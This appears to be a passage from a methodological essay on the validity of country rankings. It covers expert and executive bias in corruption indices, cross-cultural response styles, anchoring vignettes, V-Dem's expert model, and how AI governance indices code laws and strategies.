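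With 182 countries spread over about 80 points, the uncertainty ranges of immediate neighbours almost inevitably overlap. Transparency International tests whether two countries' scores differ by dividing the gap between them by the pooled standard deviation of the two countries' marks. If both countries have eight sources and the median standard error in the table, 2.10, the gap must be about 8 points to pass this test. Under those assumptions, a country on 40 points, in 84th place, is distinguishable only from countries in about 61st place or higher and 120th place or lower.

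The organisation is less careful in its publicity. It announced in a press release that the number of countries scoring above 80 had fallen from 12. The table now has five, but Sweden and Switzerland scored exactly 80, so one more point each would have made it seven.

### Strict and lenient evaluators

Hawken and Munck compared 23 measures of corruption covering 210 countries and territories between 1996 and 2007. They grouped the measures by type of evaluator and compared how each type rated the same countries in the same years. Commercial risk agencies were the strictest, followed by non-governmental organisations and then business executives. Development banks and the general public were the most lenient and did not differ from each other.

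The gap between commercial agencies' and development banks' ratings was 14.7% of the scale. For comparison, Hawken and Munck looked at three development banks whose staff rate countries using the same guidelines, and found differences of only 1.5% to 3.0%. So ordinary differences in raters' judgement are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

This matters because the mix of evaluators differs between countries and years. Hawken and Munck gave every country the same five marks, one for each kind of evaluator, and then combined them using the sources the index had actually used for each country and year. A consistent method would have given all countries the same score in every year. Instead, scores differed between regions, and the world average fell from 0.432 in 2002 to 0.402 in 2006, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the marks had not changed.

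The 2012 method addresses part of this criticism. Subtracting each source's mean removes its general strictness, so a harsh agency no longer lowers the scores of the countries it rates. But Hawken and Munck also found that strictness varies by region, which a single global mean cannot correct for. For example, business executives were relatively generous to the Middle East and North Africa and relatively harsh on South and East Asia.

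The 2025 table shows a similar pattern. Two executive surveys, by IMD and the World Economic Forum, cover many regions. Their scores average 26 points higher than those of the other sources in the six Gulf monarchies, but 12.5 points lower in the seven Latin American countries that both surveys cover.

| Country | Average of the two executive surveys | Average of the other sources | Published score |
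|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 82.5 | 37.4 | 50 |
| Oman | 76.0 | 42.6 | 52 |
| Qatar | 78.0 | 51.3 | 58 |
| Chile | 50.5 | 67.0 | 63 |
| Colombia | 24.5 | 41.0 | 37 |
| Brazil | 20.0 | 39.7 | 35 |

Executives rate Bahrain far ahead of Chile, while all the other sources put Chile well in front. The executives may be right about what they see, since the Forum asks them how often firms pay bribes for things like permits and public contracts. Other sources also consider whether anyone can hold rulers to account for public money, and a monarchy can have honest customs officers but no independent audit. Executives in the Gulf may also be more reluctant to criticise the government. *Experts and Questions* (2021) warns of pitfalls in using businesspeople as expert respondents and in how surveys word questions about corruption, and both could affect these ratings.

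The IMF's regulation pillar, which also uses the Forum's survey, has the same problem. If executives in the Gulf rate their governments generously on every question, the IMF index will overstate how well those governments regulate.

### What experts believe and what people report

*Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption ?* (Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2006) tests expert opinion against surveys in West Africa and Madagascar. Between 2001 and 2003, national statistical offices asked 35,534 adults in the main cities of eight countries whether they had been victims of corruption by officials in the past year. The researchers then asked 348 experts, including academics, aid workers and senior officials, to guess how many people in one of those cities had said yes.

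On average, 13% of people had reported corruption, while the experts guessed 52%. The overestimate matters for a ranking because it varied between countries. Of the eight countries, the experts' guess was highest for Togo, at 59%, although only 9.6% of people in its capital reported corruption. Their guess was lowest for Burkina Faso, at 38%, although its reported figure of 15.2% was among the highest. Across the eight countries, the correlation between the guesses and the reports was −0.13.

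Razafindrakoto and Roubaud reject fear of the authoritarian government as an explanation for Togo's low figure. Fewer than 10% of respondents there said that democracy worked well, against 61% across the eight countries. People willing to criticize their democracy to an interviewer would probably also have mentioned a bribe.

Eight countries are too few to measure a correlation well, and a true value as high as 0.6 would be compatible with this result. The survey also covered only petty corruption, whereas the international indices include embezzlement and the buying of political influence, which households rarely witness. The survey is strong evidence that experts misjudge everyday bribery in these countries, but much weaker evidence that the indices misjudge corruption as a whole.

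Donchev and Ujhelyi (2013), in *What Do Corruption Indices Measure?*, compared perceived corruption with people's reports of bribery in an international survey of crime victims, whose 2000 round interviewed 82,662 people. The share who said an official had asked for or expected a bribe ranged from 0.1% in the United Kingdom to 36% in Uganda. This share predicted perceived corruption well on its own, but most of the effect disappeared once they controlled for other characteristics such as income, religion and legal tradition. In their largest estimate, a rise of 10 percentage points in bribery worsened a country's perceived corruption by less than half a standard deviation, about the difference between Finland and Austria. They found similar results when they used reports from 5,193 firms in 58 countries instead of citizens' reports.

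"What Do Corruption Indices Measure?" concludes that wealth and Protestant traditions make a country look less corrupt than it is. This is plausible, but the paper's regressions can't fully establish it. If rich countries really have less corruption, and the bribery survey measures it with some error, the regressions will attribute to income some of the differences in corruption that the survey misses. Perceptions will then appear to depend on income even if the experts are accurate. The paper's finding that perceptions respond less to extra bribery where bribery is already common doesn't have this weakness. It suggests that the indices probably distinguish between clean countries better than between corrupt ones.

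*Perception vs. Experience* (Gutmann, Padovano and Voigt, 2019) reports that Nicholas Charron found a robust relationship between perception and experience in 24 European countries. The paper itself uses the Global Corruption Barometer, Transparency International's survey of the public, with data on 184,018 people in 109 countries. People who reported a bribe in their household (or refused to answer) rated public institutions 4.6 points more corrupt, out of 100, than other people in the same country and year, so experience shapes opinion, but not by much.

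Gutmann and colleagues also found that citizens' average perceptions correlate at only 0.51 with the Corruption Perceptions Index, which leaves about three quarters of the variance unexplained. People with the same experience of bribery perceived more corruption where the media were freer and less where incomes were higher. A government that allows a free press may therefore look worse than one that censors it, as with the penalties in the Global Index on Responsible AI.

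### Do experts copy earlier rankings?

Razafindrakoto and Roubaud's experts may have been wrong about bribery, but their guesses agreed with the World Bank's control of corruption score, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation is negative because a high World Bank score means little corruption. The experts may have known the published scores and followed them, in which case each new rating partly repeats the last. Or they may have shared a general image of each country with the people who produced those scores. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud think the second explanation is more likely. Togo supports their view, since its poor human rights record could easily have influenced opinions about bribery there.

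Hawken and Munck call the evidence for copying anecdotal, but they doubt that the sources are independent. They report that the index's developer, Johann Graf Lambsdorff, defended it by arguing that combining sources reduces the error in each, and that the sources correlate so well that they confirm each other's validity. Neither argument, nor the World Bank team's similar reply, rules out errors that the sources share.

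Transparency International's current method addresses these problems better, but only partly. It requires sources to document their methods, and some sources have their raters work separately. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, uses two experts for each country, usually one local and one foreign, and the second rates the country independently. This prevents one expert from following the other, but both may still remember last year's ranking. Transparency International also now publishes each source's converted scores, which Hawken and Munck had criticised it for withholding, so outsiders can look for patterns such as the one in the Gulf.

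Experts who copy existing rankings could well be a greater danger for AI governance indices than for the Corruption Perceptions Index. Most experts have lived with corruption as a public issue for decades, but many will have little direct knowledge of how a foreign government supervises algorithms, and newspapers report the existing rankings widely.

### Looking for outside checks on AI governance

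Victims of bribery know what happened to them, and some corruption leaves physical traces. The economist Benjamin Olken compared Indonesian villagers' opinions about corruption in a local road project with an objective measure of it, and found the opinions informative but biased. AI governance has a few possible counterparts to these checks.

Enforcement actions are the most concrete evidence, because a fine shows that somebody applied a rule. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million. All three acted under data protection law, so an index that counts only AI legislation would miss the fines. The number of fines would not work as a score, because a country with none may have companies that comply or an inactive regulator. Gutmann and colleagues note that even court statistics on corruption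 are rarely comparable between countries.

Public registers list the algorithms that government bodies use. At least four national governments publish something of this kind: Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. Researchers can use these registers to check an index's claims about AI in public services. But a government's list may be long because the government is open rather than because it uses a lot of AI, and four rich countries are far too few to validate a ranking of 195.

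Incident databases cover more countries. The two best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, rely heavily on news reports, so they probably have the same bias towards countries with free media.

Inspections would be the nearest equivalent to Olken's road study. An inspector could draw a random sample of AI systems from a register and check whether each has a risk assessment and whether the official who is supposed to review its decisions ever overturns one. This would show whether the rules are followed in practice, but only in countries that let inspectors in.

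Surveys of victims are harder to adapt to AI governance, because people know when they have paid a bribe but often do not know that an algorithm refused them a benefit. Companies and officials are better placed to answer. A survey could ask firms whether they use AI and, if so, whether a regulator has asked for documents about it in the past twelve months. The Global Corruption Barometer similarly asks about contact with public offices before asking about bribes, so that people who never met an official do not count as evidence of honesty.

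An index compiler could then repeat the African experiment by asking its own country researchers to guess the firms' answers. Eight countries would again be too few, because a study would need about 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between guesses and answers. The Global Center on AI Governance already has a local researcher for every country it covers, so its main expense would be the survey of firms.

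## How people in different countries use rating scales

Experts who know the same facts about a country and think the same of them can still give it different marks, such as a 5 and a 4 on a seven-point scale. Survey researchers use the term "response style" for a habit of using a scale in a certain way, whatever the question. If a response style is common in one country and rare in another, it shifts the national averages and can change any ranking based on them.

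### Four habits and how to measure them

| Response style | What the respondent tends to do | Usual measure | Effect on a national average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescent | Agree with statements | Share of agreement across unrelated or contradictory statements | Raises it where agreeing earns a higher mark |
| Extreme | Choose the ends of the scale | Share of answers at 1 or 7 | Pushes it away from the midpoint |
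| Midpoint | Choose the middle | Share of answers at 4 | Pulls it towards the midpoint |
| Socially desirable | Give the answer that makes a good impression | Agreement with flattering statements that are almost never true, such as never having lied | Raises it on flattering questions |

Researchers need many questions to measure any of these habits. Someone who agrees with five statements in favour of AI regulation may simply support it, but someone who also agrees with statements about food, religion and traffic probably has a habit of agreeing. Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005) used a stricter method, counting how often people agreed with both statements in a contradictory pair, one worded positively and the other negatively.

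He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, looked for the same habits in answers to factual questions, using an OECD survey of the skills of 152,514 adults in 22 countries. They measured extreme responding as the share of answers at either end of the scale, "never" or "every day", on 15 questions about how often people do certain things. They measured midpoint responding as the share of middle answers to 15 other questions, and acquiescence as the share of "yes" answers to 12 yes-or-no questions. The three measures were correlated, and they concluded that response styles affect answers to factual questions too.

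That conclusion is open to doubt, because a factory worker who says he "never" writes reports may be telling the truth. Less educated people gave more extreme answers, but differences in their jobs could explain this even if they used the scale in the same way as everyone else. Lipinski and colleagues' suggestion that answers to factual questions are easier to compare between countries could therefore still be right, though nobody has shown that it is.

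### How much countries differ

*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarizes Harzing's well-known 2006 study of how people in 26 countries use rating scales. Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the middle most often. People in southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed more readily than people in northern and western Europe. Respondents in China and Hong Kong often chose the middle and rarely disagreed, while those in Malaysia and India did almost the reverse. Malaysians of Chinese descent generally fell between the Malays and the mainland Chinese, so a country's average response style can depend on who is in the sample.

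Later surveys found similar results. Research Live's *Lost in translation?* describes a study of 20,000 people in ten countries, in which Brazilians and Mexicans gave extreme answers most often and the Japanese far less often. ADP Research Institute's *Response Scales Across Countries* (2021) sorts 25 countries into groups whose acquiescence index runs from 0.35 to 0.78.

Researchers agree less about the causes. Johnson and colleagues studied extreme responding in 19 countries and acquiescence in ten. They and Harzing both found more acquiescence in collectivist countries, where people define themselves mainly through their groups. But in countries where people accept large differences in power or dislike uncertainty, Johnson and colleagues found less acquiescence, while Harzing found more. A compiler therefore can't use a country's cultural scores to work out how many points to deduct.

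Countries' response styles are only partly consistent from one survey to the next. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, by Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, reports that national acquiescence scores from different surveys correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7, even though the questions and samples differed. He and van de Vijver compared their results with a survey of attitudes in 21 of the same countries and found a correlation of 0.51 for extreme responding, but only 0.38 for midpoint responding and 0.32 for acquiescence. With so few countries, the last two correlations could be due to chance. Even a correlation of 0.7 leaves half the variation between countries unexplained, so an adjustment worked out on one survey will often be wrong for another.

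Response styles also depend on the format of the question. In Smith and colleagues' data from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, acquiescence on ordinary agree–disagree scales was strongest in cultures that value harmony and similarity. When people instead said how much they resembled a person in a short description, it was strongest in cultures that value self-reliance. *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross‐national comparisons* (Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras, 2006) likewise reports that differences in style between countries changed with the wording and the type of scale.

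Differences in how people use rating scales could explain part of the gap between countries in a survey by Oksanen and colleagues of people's confidence in learning AI. Japan had the lowest total and Brazil the highest, about 1.9 points apart per statement on a scale from 1 to 7. The scale's scalar invariance doesn't rule out this explanation, because a habit of agreeing raises the scores on all five statements together. Response style is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but its effect might well be large enough to change the order of the countries in between.

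### Executives and officials as judges of their own country

The largest source of such ratings in AI indices is the World Economic Forum's Executive Opinion Survey. According to Marsh's *Global risks for business regional and country level perceptions*, more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies took part in 2025, or about 95 per economy. They rate conditions in their own country, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7.

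At least six of the IMF's indicators come from the Forum, according to Puerta Pereira's list. Five of them, including graduates' skills and wage flexibility, are in the pillar on human capital and labour markets, and the sixth, on legal frameworks, is in the regulation pillar. The older Oxford Insights index used the survey for its measures of innovation and infrastructure, according to *Data Critique*, a page hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles. The index also drew on the Network Readiness Index, which takes five items from the Forum, so the same executives' opinions entered it both directly and indirectly.

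Executives answer IMD's survey on a scale from 1 to 6, which IMD converts to a scale from 0 to 10. A response habit that shifts answers by half a point therefore shifts the converted scores by a full point.

Other projects also ask officials to rate themselves. Public First surveyed 3,335 public sector workers, about 300 in each of ten countries, including Japan, India and Brazil, which differ sharply in the studies of response style. Apolitical (2026), a learning platform for governments, reports on 5,000 public servants in 26 countries who chose to take its free AI readiness check. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* bases its AI maturity scores on central governments' answers about their own strategies, safeguards and uses of AI. Most of these questions are factual, so extreme or midpoint responding matters less, but governments have an incentive to describe themselves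 favourably.

Executives and officials who rate their own country lack a common reference point. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* gives the example of an economy that seems moderate to a Yemeni and destitute to a Kuwaiti. Likewise, an executive in Estonia may compare the country's AI rules with Finland's, while one in Paraguay compares them with Bolivia's. Even if both judge accurately and use the scale in the same way, their ratings would not be comparable.

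Because a bias like this affects every score alike, researchers can't detect it from the answers unless some executives have also rated another country. IMD reduces the problem a little by choosing senior executives with an international outlook who have lived and worked in the country for at least a year. They have probably seen how things work in other countries, though not all in the same ones.

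### What half a point does to a ranking

Suppose the legal frameworks of two countries, A and B, adapt equally well to digital business, and the true level in both is 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Executives in A give 4.0 on average, while executives in B rate more generously and give 4.5. The half-point difference is a cautious assumption. The Forum gives the example of a country where people use only the marks from 3 to 7. If they squeezed the whole scale evenly into that range, a true 4 would become a 5.

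Suppose national averages on this item run from 2.5 to 6.0. Rescaling by the lowest and highest country averages, as the IMF does, divides the half-point gap by 3.5 instead of the full scale's 6 points, which makes the rescaled gap larger. In the table, this item is one of two in its pillar, the pillar is one of four in the index, and both countries score 50 on everything else.

| Step | Country A | Country B | Gap |
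|---|---|---|---|
| True level, 1–7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Average mark, 1–7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled from 1–7 to 0–100 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 8.3 |
| Rescaled from 2.5–6.0 to 0–100 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 14.3 |
| Pillar average | 46.4 | 53.6 | 7.1 |
| Index total | 49.1 | 50.9 | 1.8 |

The 1.8-point difference puts B about five places above A, although only one item is biased. This estimate is based on the 2025 Oxford Insights scores reported by the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais, in which Egypt is 51st with 57.53 and Lebanon is 113th with 34.38, an average of about 0.37 points per place. Scores are at least as close together between 50th and 60th in the corrected table.

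A habit of rating generously would rarely affect only one item. If B's executives are half a point more generous on all six of the Forum's items in the IMF index, and each item has a similar range, the human capital pillar rises by 5/11 of 14.3 points, or 6.5, because five of its eleven entries come from the Forum. The regulation pillar rises by 7.1. The total rises by (6.5 + 7.1) / 4 = 3.4 points, or 0.034 on the IMF's scale from 0 to 1. That is more than the 0.03 gap between Singapore and the United States, and would move a country about nine places in the middle of a table spaced like the Oxford one.

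The opposite habit would lower a country's score by as much. If executives' marks have a standard deviation of 1 within a country, surveying 95 of them estimates the national average with a sampling error of about 0.2 either way, less than half of the bias.

### Corrections that use only the respondents' own answers

The simplest remedy is to balance the questions. Suppose a survey asks executives to rate two statements, that the rules on AI are clear and that they are confusing. Executives in A give both statements 4.0, while executives in B, who agree too readily, give both 4.5. The compiler reverses the second score by subtracting it from 8, which gives 4.0 in A and 3.5 in B. Both countries then average 4.0, so B's tendency to agree no longer raises its score.

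An analyst can also correct for acquiescence inside the factor model by adding a second factor that raises every answer, while the construct raises answers to positive statements and lowers answers to negative ones. This assumes that acquiescence is equally strong on both kinds of statement. Diamantopoulos and colleagues found that response style changes with the wording, which is evidence against that assumption. The method also does not correct for extreme responding or differences in reference points.

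Pirralha and Weber (2020), in *Correction for measurement error in invariance testing*, drew on information from outside the survey to correct for how people in different countries use rating scales. Other researchers had used experiments on 3,726 questions to predict how much a question's format distorts the answers in each country. Pirralha and Weber set the distortions in their model to these predicted values, then tested whether people in different countries understood the questions in the same way. This keeps an analyst from mistaking a reaction to the format for a difference in meaning. The method works only for question types and languages that the experiments cover, and Pirralha and Weber could apply it to 19 country groups, all in a European survey.

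The second common remedy is to score each answer relative to the respondent's own average. The analyst subtracts the person's average mark over all questions, which removes acquiescence, and often divides by the person's standard deviation, which removes extreme responding. In the example, an executive in B who gives legal frameworks 4.5 and averages 4.5 over the whole questionnaire gets a score of 0, the same as one in A who gives them 4.0 and averages 4.0.

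Scoring within the respondent subtracts each person's average rating from their answers, so an executive who gives 6 to everything because everything in the country works well gets 0 on every question. The method assumes that people's true average is the same in every country. That is reasonable for a questionnaire about personal values, where everyone holds some values above others, but wrong for a survey meant to find out which countries have better conditions. The method can show that a country's legal framework is better than its infrastructure, but it can't rank countries.

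Harzing and colleagues found in 2009 that asking people to rank answers in order of preference, instead of rating them, completely removed differences in response style between countries. But if an executive ranks a country's courts above its broadband, that doesn't show how either compares with another country's. In the same study, moving from a five-point to a seven-point scale reduced extreme and midpoint responding, though it did little to reduce the tendency to agree or disagree.

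### Anchoring vignettes

A vignette is a short description of an invented person or case. If people in two countries rate the same vignette differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) used these differences to correct people's ratings of themselves.

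In its simplest form, with two vignettes, the corrected rating is

μ = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

where *y* is the respondent's mark for their own situation and z₁ and z₂ are their marks for the weaker and the stronger vignette. Suppose executives in A give the two vignettes 2.0 and 6.0. Executives in B, who are half a point more generous, give 2.5 and 6.5. Then μ is (4.0 − 2.0) / 4 = 0.5 in A and (4.5 − 2.5) / 4 = 0.5 in B, so the two countries come out level, as they should.

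King and colleagues asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans did, even though Mexicans had recently voted a ruling party out of office and nothing similar had happened in China.

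Respondents also rated five invented people who lacked clean drinking water. The one with the least influence could not vote, believed nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that person's. In a model that controlled for age, sex and education, China scored 0.67 standard deviations above Mexico before correction with these ratings and 0.36 below after it. The main reason for the reversal was that Chinese respondents chose "little say" over "no say" at a much lower level of influence.

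This is the clearest demonstration that scale use can reverse a comparison between countries, though it covers only five provinces and no one can observe people's true influence. King and colleagues therefore ran a second test on eyesight, which can be measured. People in China and Slovakia reported almost the same difficulty in recognising someone across a road. After the correction, the Chinese respondents had clearly worse sight, and an eye chart showed the same. This supports the direction of the correction but not its size, because the eye chart and the survey use different units.

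The vignette method needs two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people judge the vignette and their own situation by the same standard. An executive who knowingly overrates their own government, out of pride or fear, has no reason to overrate an invented one. Vignettes therefore correct for differences in how generously people rate and what they compare against, but not for socially desirable answers.

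The second assumption is vignette equivalence, which means that respondents everywhere understand the description in the same way. When King and colleagues tested a question about the health of someone who could run 20 kilometres, some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill. Writing vignettes about AI governance would be at least as difficult. A regulator that fines a company for using facial recognition may seem effective to an executive in Germany and obstructive to one in Singapore. The writer of a vignette would have to describe plain facts, such as how many staff a regulator has and how many complaints it resolved, and check that respondents in every country rank the cases in the same order.

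Adding vignettes to a survey takes only modest extra work. King and colleagues found that two or three well-chosen vignettes provide much of the benefit, and that only a random part of the sample needs to answer them. If marks for a vignette have a standard deviation of 1, the average from the Forum's 95 executives per economy would have a standard error of about 0.10, so a tendency to mark half a point too high or too low would be easy to detect.

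### V-Dem's model for experts

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, has the same problem with experts. About five experts rate each country on each question, and most rate only one country. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project puts their ratings on one scale.

One of the questions is how free a country is from political killings, from 0 (killings are systematic) to 4 (there are none). In the model, expert *r* perceives the true level *z* with some error and gives mark *k* if the perceived level lies between two of that expert's own thresholds, τ(r,k−1) and τ(r,k). Suppose two experts both perceive a level of 0.8. An expert whose boundary between "somewhat respected" (2) and "mostly respected" (3) is 0.5 gives a 3, and one whose boundary is 1.0 gives a 2. The World Bank's governance model,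 by contrast, assigns each source one starting point and one unit for all countries.

The thresholds can only come from cases that several experts have rated. Pemstein and colleagues use three kinds:

- Bridge coders rate a second country over a long period. If an expert on Chile gives Sweden lower marks than the Swedish experts do, the model treats that expert as strict and raises the estimate for Chile.
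- Lateral coders rate several other countries for a single year, usually 2012.
- Since 2016, experts have also rated vignettes about imaginary countries, which need no local knowledge. Response rates have often approached 80% among returning experts.

The estimate for a country is a weighted average of the experts' adjusted perceptions and a starting value, which is the average of the raw marks put on a standard scale. Experts whose marks follow the true level more closely get more weight. Where few experts overlap, the estimate stays close to the starting value and the model does not correct the difference in scale use. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that between one and three countries per question have no link to the rest.

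The model also assumes that an expert applies the same thresholds to every country. The marks from lateral coders give some reason to doubt this. In some cases they differed so much from the marks of a country's regular experts that the published scores jumped in the year the lateral coders covered. The lateral coders may have known less about the country, or they may have judged it by a different standard from the one they used for their own. V-Dem now uses their marks only to estimate thresholds, as if they were vignettes. Experts on the nineteenth century also gave more generous marks than experts on the present, probably because they judged each country by the standards of its time. V-Dem adjusts for that separately.

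The V-Dem team must also decide beforehand how much experts' thresholds are likely to vary within and between countries. Pemstein and colleagues call their choice "somewhat arbitrary" and plan to use the vignettes to improve it. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) found in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* that simple averages of experts' ratings can be inaccurate when thresholds differ. In their later simulations, V-Dem's model usually did as well as the alternatives or better. Both researchers belong to the V-Dem team, and simulations can't show how much real experts' thresholds differ. Even so, V-Dem collects the overlapping ratings that make a correction possible.

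### What the index compilers do

None of the main AI indices documents its own correction for response styles. Two of the organisations that supply the ratings take steps to address them, and both describe these steps in the World Bank's *Session 1* (2025), a set of slides on surveys of firms.

IMD rejects questionnaires that average below 1.2 or above 5.6 on its 1-to-6 scale, or in which more than 85% of the answers are identical. This removes careless respondents and the most extreme ones, but not an executive whose answers are all half a point too generous.

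The Forum also corrects the scores of "some economies", which it does not name in the slides. It compares each country's average survey score with its average score on hard data, fits a regression line across countries, and moves the survey scores of the chosen countries towards the line. The Forum calls the problem acquiescence, but its examples concern people who avoid the ends of the scale and people who compare their country with different neighbours. If people compress a scale from 1 to 7 into the range from 3 to 7, a true 1 becomes a 3 but a true 7 stays a 7, so moving all of a country's scores by the same amount can't undo the distortion.

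The bigger difficulty is that the regression treats as error any gap between a country's survey average and the average its hard data predict. Suppose country B's hard data predict a survey average of 4.0 and its executives give 4.5. The Forum can't tell whether the executives are generous or the government is better than its statistics suggest, and the adjustment shrinks the gap in either case. Yet the Forum runs the survey to capture things that statistics don't cover. Countries with good statistics are mostly rich, so the correction also ties the survey more closely to income. The corrected scores will agree with hard data partly because of the correction, so an index that combines the two, as the IMF's does, counts some of the same information twice.

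The correction also has not closed the gap in the Corruption Perceptions Index between executives' ratings of the Gulf monarchies and those from other sources. Fear may explain this gap as much as rating style does, since some of the organisations that distribute the Forum's survey are close to governments. The Forum says that its partners must be independent of government, but according to the slides, 20 of about 120 partners are ministries or state-linked bodies. The Forum also says that partners cannot see the answers, but this reassures respondents only if they believe it.

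## How laws and strategies are turned into scores

Indicators coded from laws and strategies avoid the response styles that distort surveys, because researchers read the documents rather than ask executives about them. The scores still depend on which documents the researchers find, which of those the index counts as AI policy, and how the researchers code doubtful cases.

### One question, from search to mark

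The AI and Democratic Values Index, whose 2026 edition covers 90 countries, assesses whether each has an independent agency or mechanism to oversee AI. Rotenberg (2026), who founded the organisation that publishes the index, states in the slides *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* that the evidence must come from legal texts, official actions and other primary documents. For Canada, the evidence would include a Privacy Commissioner who has investigated Clearview AI and OpenAI, a directive on automated decisions in the public sector, and an AI bill that failed to pass Parliament.

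The researcher must then answer yes (1 point), partly (0.5) or no (0). Someone who thinks the Commissioner's investigations amount to oversight of AI will give 1, while someone who wants a body that can also act when no personal data are involved will give 0.5. Rotenberg praises the Commissioner but also recommends that Canada ensure independent oversight of AI systems, so either mark is defensible. The choice changes Canada's total by 0.5 points, about 4% of the maximum score of 12.

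The publisher has replaced some of these judgements with fixed rules. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) explains that the mark for implementing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights now follows Freedom House's labels of "Free", "Partly Free" and "Not Free". Researchers will always agree on that mark, but it depends on Freedom House's judgement. The same edition gave Canada, France, Japan and South Korea top marks for implementing the OECD's AI principles because they had been central to developing and implementing the framework. Helping to write principles is weak evidence of following them at home, and most countries had no chance to earn the mark that way.

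Researchers for the first Global Index on Responsible AI counted only activities between November 2021 and November 2023, according to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). This window was the same for every country, but a law passed in December 2023 added nothing to a country's score until the second edition came out in July 2026.

Governments can sometimes correct the evidence behind their scores. CAIDP asks readers to send in revisions, and Iida and colleagues invite governments to submit evidence for the 2026 edition of the Oxford Insights index. These submissions help fill gaps, but they mostly push scores up, because a ministry will report a strategy that the researchers missed but won't mention that it doesn't enforce a law. Ministries with staff who follow the rankings are also more likely to submit corrections.

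### Who checks the researcher

Iida and colleagues list fifteen researchers for 195 countries, or thirteen countries each. The AGILE Index has a team of thirteen for 40 countries. A small central team can apply one standard everywhere, but its members are unlikely to read all the official languages involved. The Global Center on AI Governance has one researcher per country. These researchers know the language and the local institutions, but they may differ on what counts as a good rule.

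The Global Center does the most to keep its researchers consistent. For the first edition, it worked with 16 regional hubs, according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results*. LIRNEasia, one of the two Asian hubs, supervised researchers in 15 countries and used guidelines to approve or reject each questionnaire before review. For the second edition, the *Invitation to Collaborate* sent to possible research partners mentions about 20 hours of training.

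A supervisor who reads a completed questionnaire can spot a wrong mark, but won't notice a missing law without repeating the search. A lenient hub also raises the scores of all its countries. IDFI, a Georgian organisation, supervised Central Asia in the first edition, while other hubs supervised most of the rest of Asia. If the second edition kept this arrangement, a difference in strictness between hubs could explain some of Kyrgyzstan's surprising lead over South Korea and Singapore.

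None of these publishers appears to report how often two coders give the same mark. A percentage alone would not be enough, because coders can agree by chance. Suppose two researchers answer a yes-or-no question for 100 countries, each says yes for 90, and they agree on 90. Two people who each said yes at random nine times in ten would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is only moderate agreement.

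Agreement between raters matters most for questions that need judgement, and those are also the questions that separate the countries. All 40 countries in the AGILE Index have published a national AI strategy, so all 40 get 100 points for having one. Their scores in this part of the index differ according to whether the strategy contains an implementation plan, an ethical component and measures for training. Zeng and colleagues give 100 points for an implementation plan if the strategy has verifiable targets or specific, actionable measures, and 0 if it is vague. Two careful readers could easily disagree about that, which would move the average of the four strategy indicators by 25 points. Zeng and colleagues do not mention a second coder for these marks in their account of the method. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which scores AI providers instead of countries, does check agreement between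 raters.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot find

A policy document adds nothing to a country's score if the researcher doesn't find it. Suppose country A's policies are worth 60 points, but the government publishes them on scattered websites in a language that few outsiders read. The researcher finds 60% of them, so A scores 36. Country B's policies are worth only 45 points, but B translates everything into English. The researcher finds 90% of them, so B scores 40.5 and ranks above A.

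In the factor model, this lowers A's loading but doesn't change its intercept, so governments that do more lose more points. A loses 24 points, while an equally obscure government whose policies are worth 20 points loses 8. Adding a fixed bonus for countries that are hard to research therefore wouldn't correct the scores.

Many countries are hard to research. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) found that too many African strategies are unpublished or inaccessible and that consultations go undocumented. A government that consulted its citizens about AI but kept no public record will get the same score for participation as one that never consulted them.

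China is the best-known case. Iida and colleagues say its score is probably too low because of secrecy, missing data on deployment, and a technology sector that operates largely independently of Western platforms and standards. They think that complete information would place China higher than eighth, and that its gap with the United States is almost certainly narrower than the ranking suggests.

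The pillar scores support the deployment explanation more than the platform one. China scores 92.50 on policy capacity and 91.14 on governance, and it is second only to the United States on both AI infrastructure and development and diffusion. Its only low score is 49.02 on public sector adoption, where a researcher needs to know what officials actually use. Chinese developers are also easy to see on some Western platforms. Zeng and colleagues counted prominent open models and datasets from 40 countries on the American platform Hugging Face, and found that China and the United States together account for more than 70% of them.

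Iida and colleagues add that China's rise in the ranking reflects growing evidence, so part of it may only show that outsiders now see more. The same doubt applies to Turkmenistan, which scores 8.13 on public sector adoption, and Eritrea, which scores 0.00, because an outsider can hardly tell a government that does nothing from one that publishes nothing. *Measuring What Matters* marks missing evidence as "Unknown" instead of treating it as a no. An index of countries could do the same and publish two scores for each country, one that counts unknowns as zero and one that leaves them out. A wide gap between the two would show that the researchers had found little evidence.

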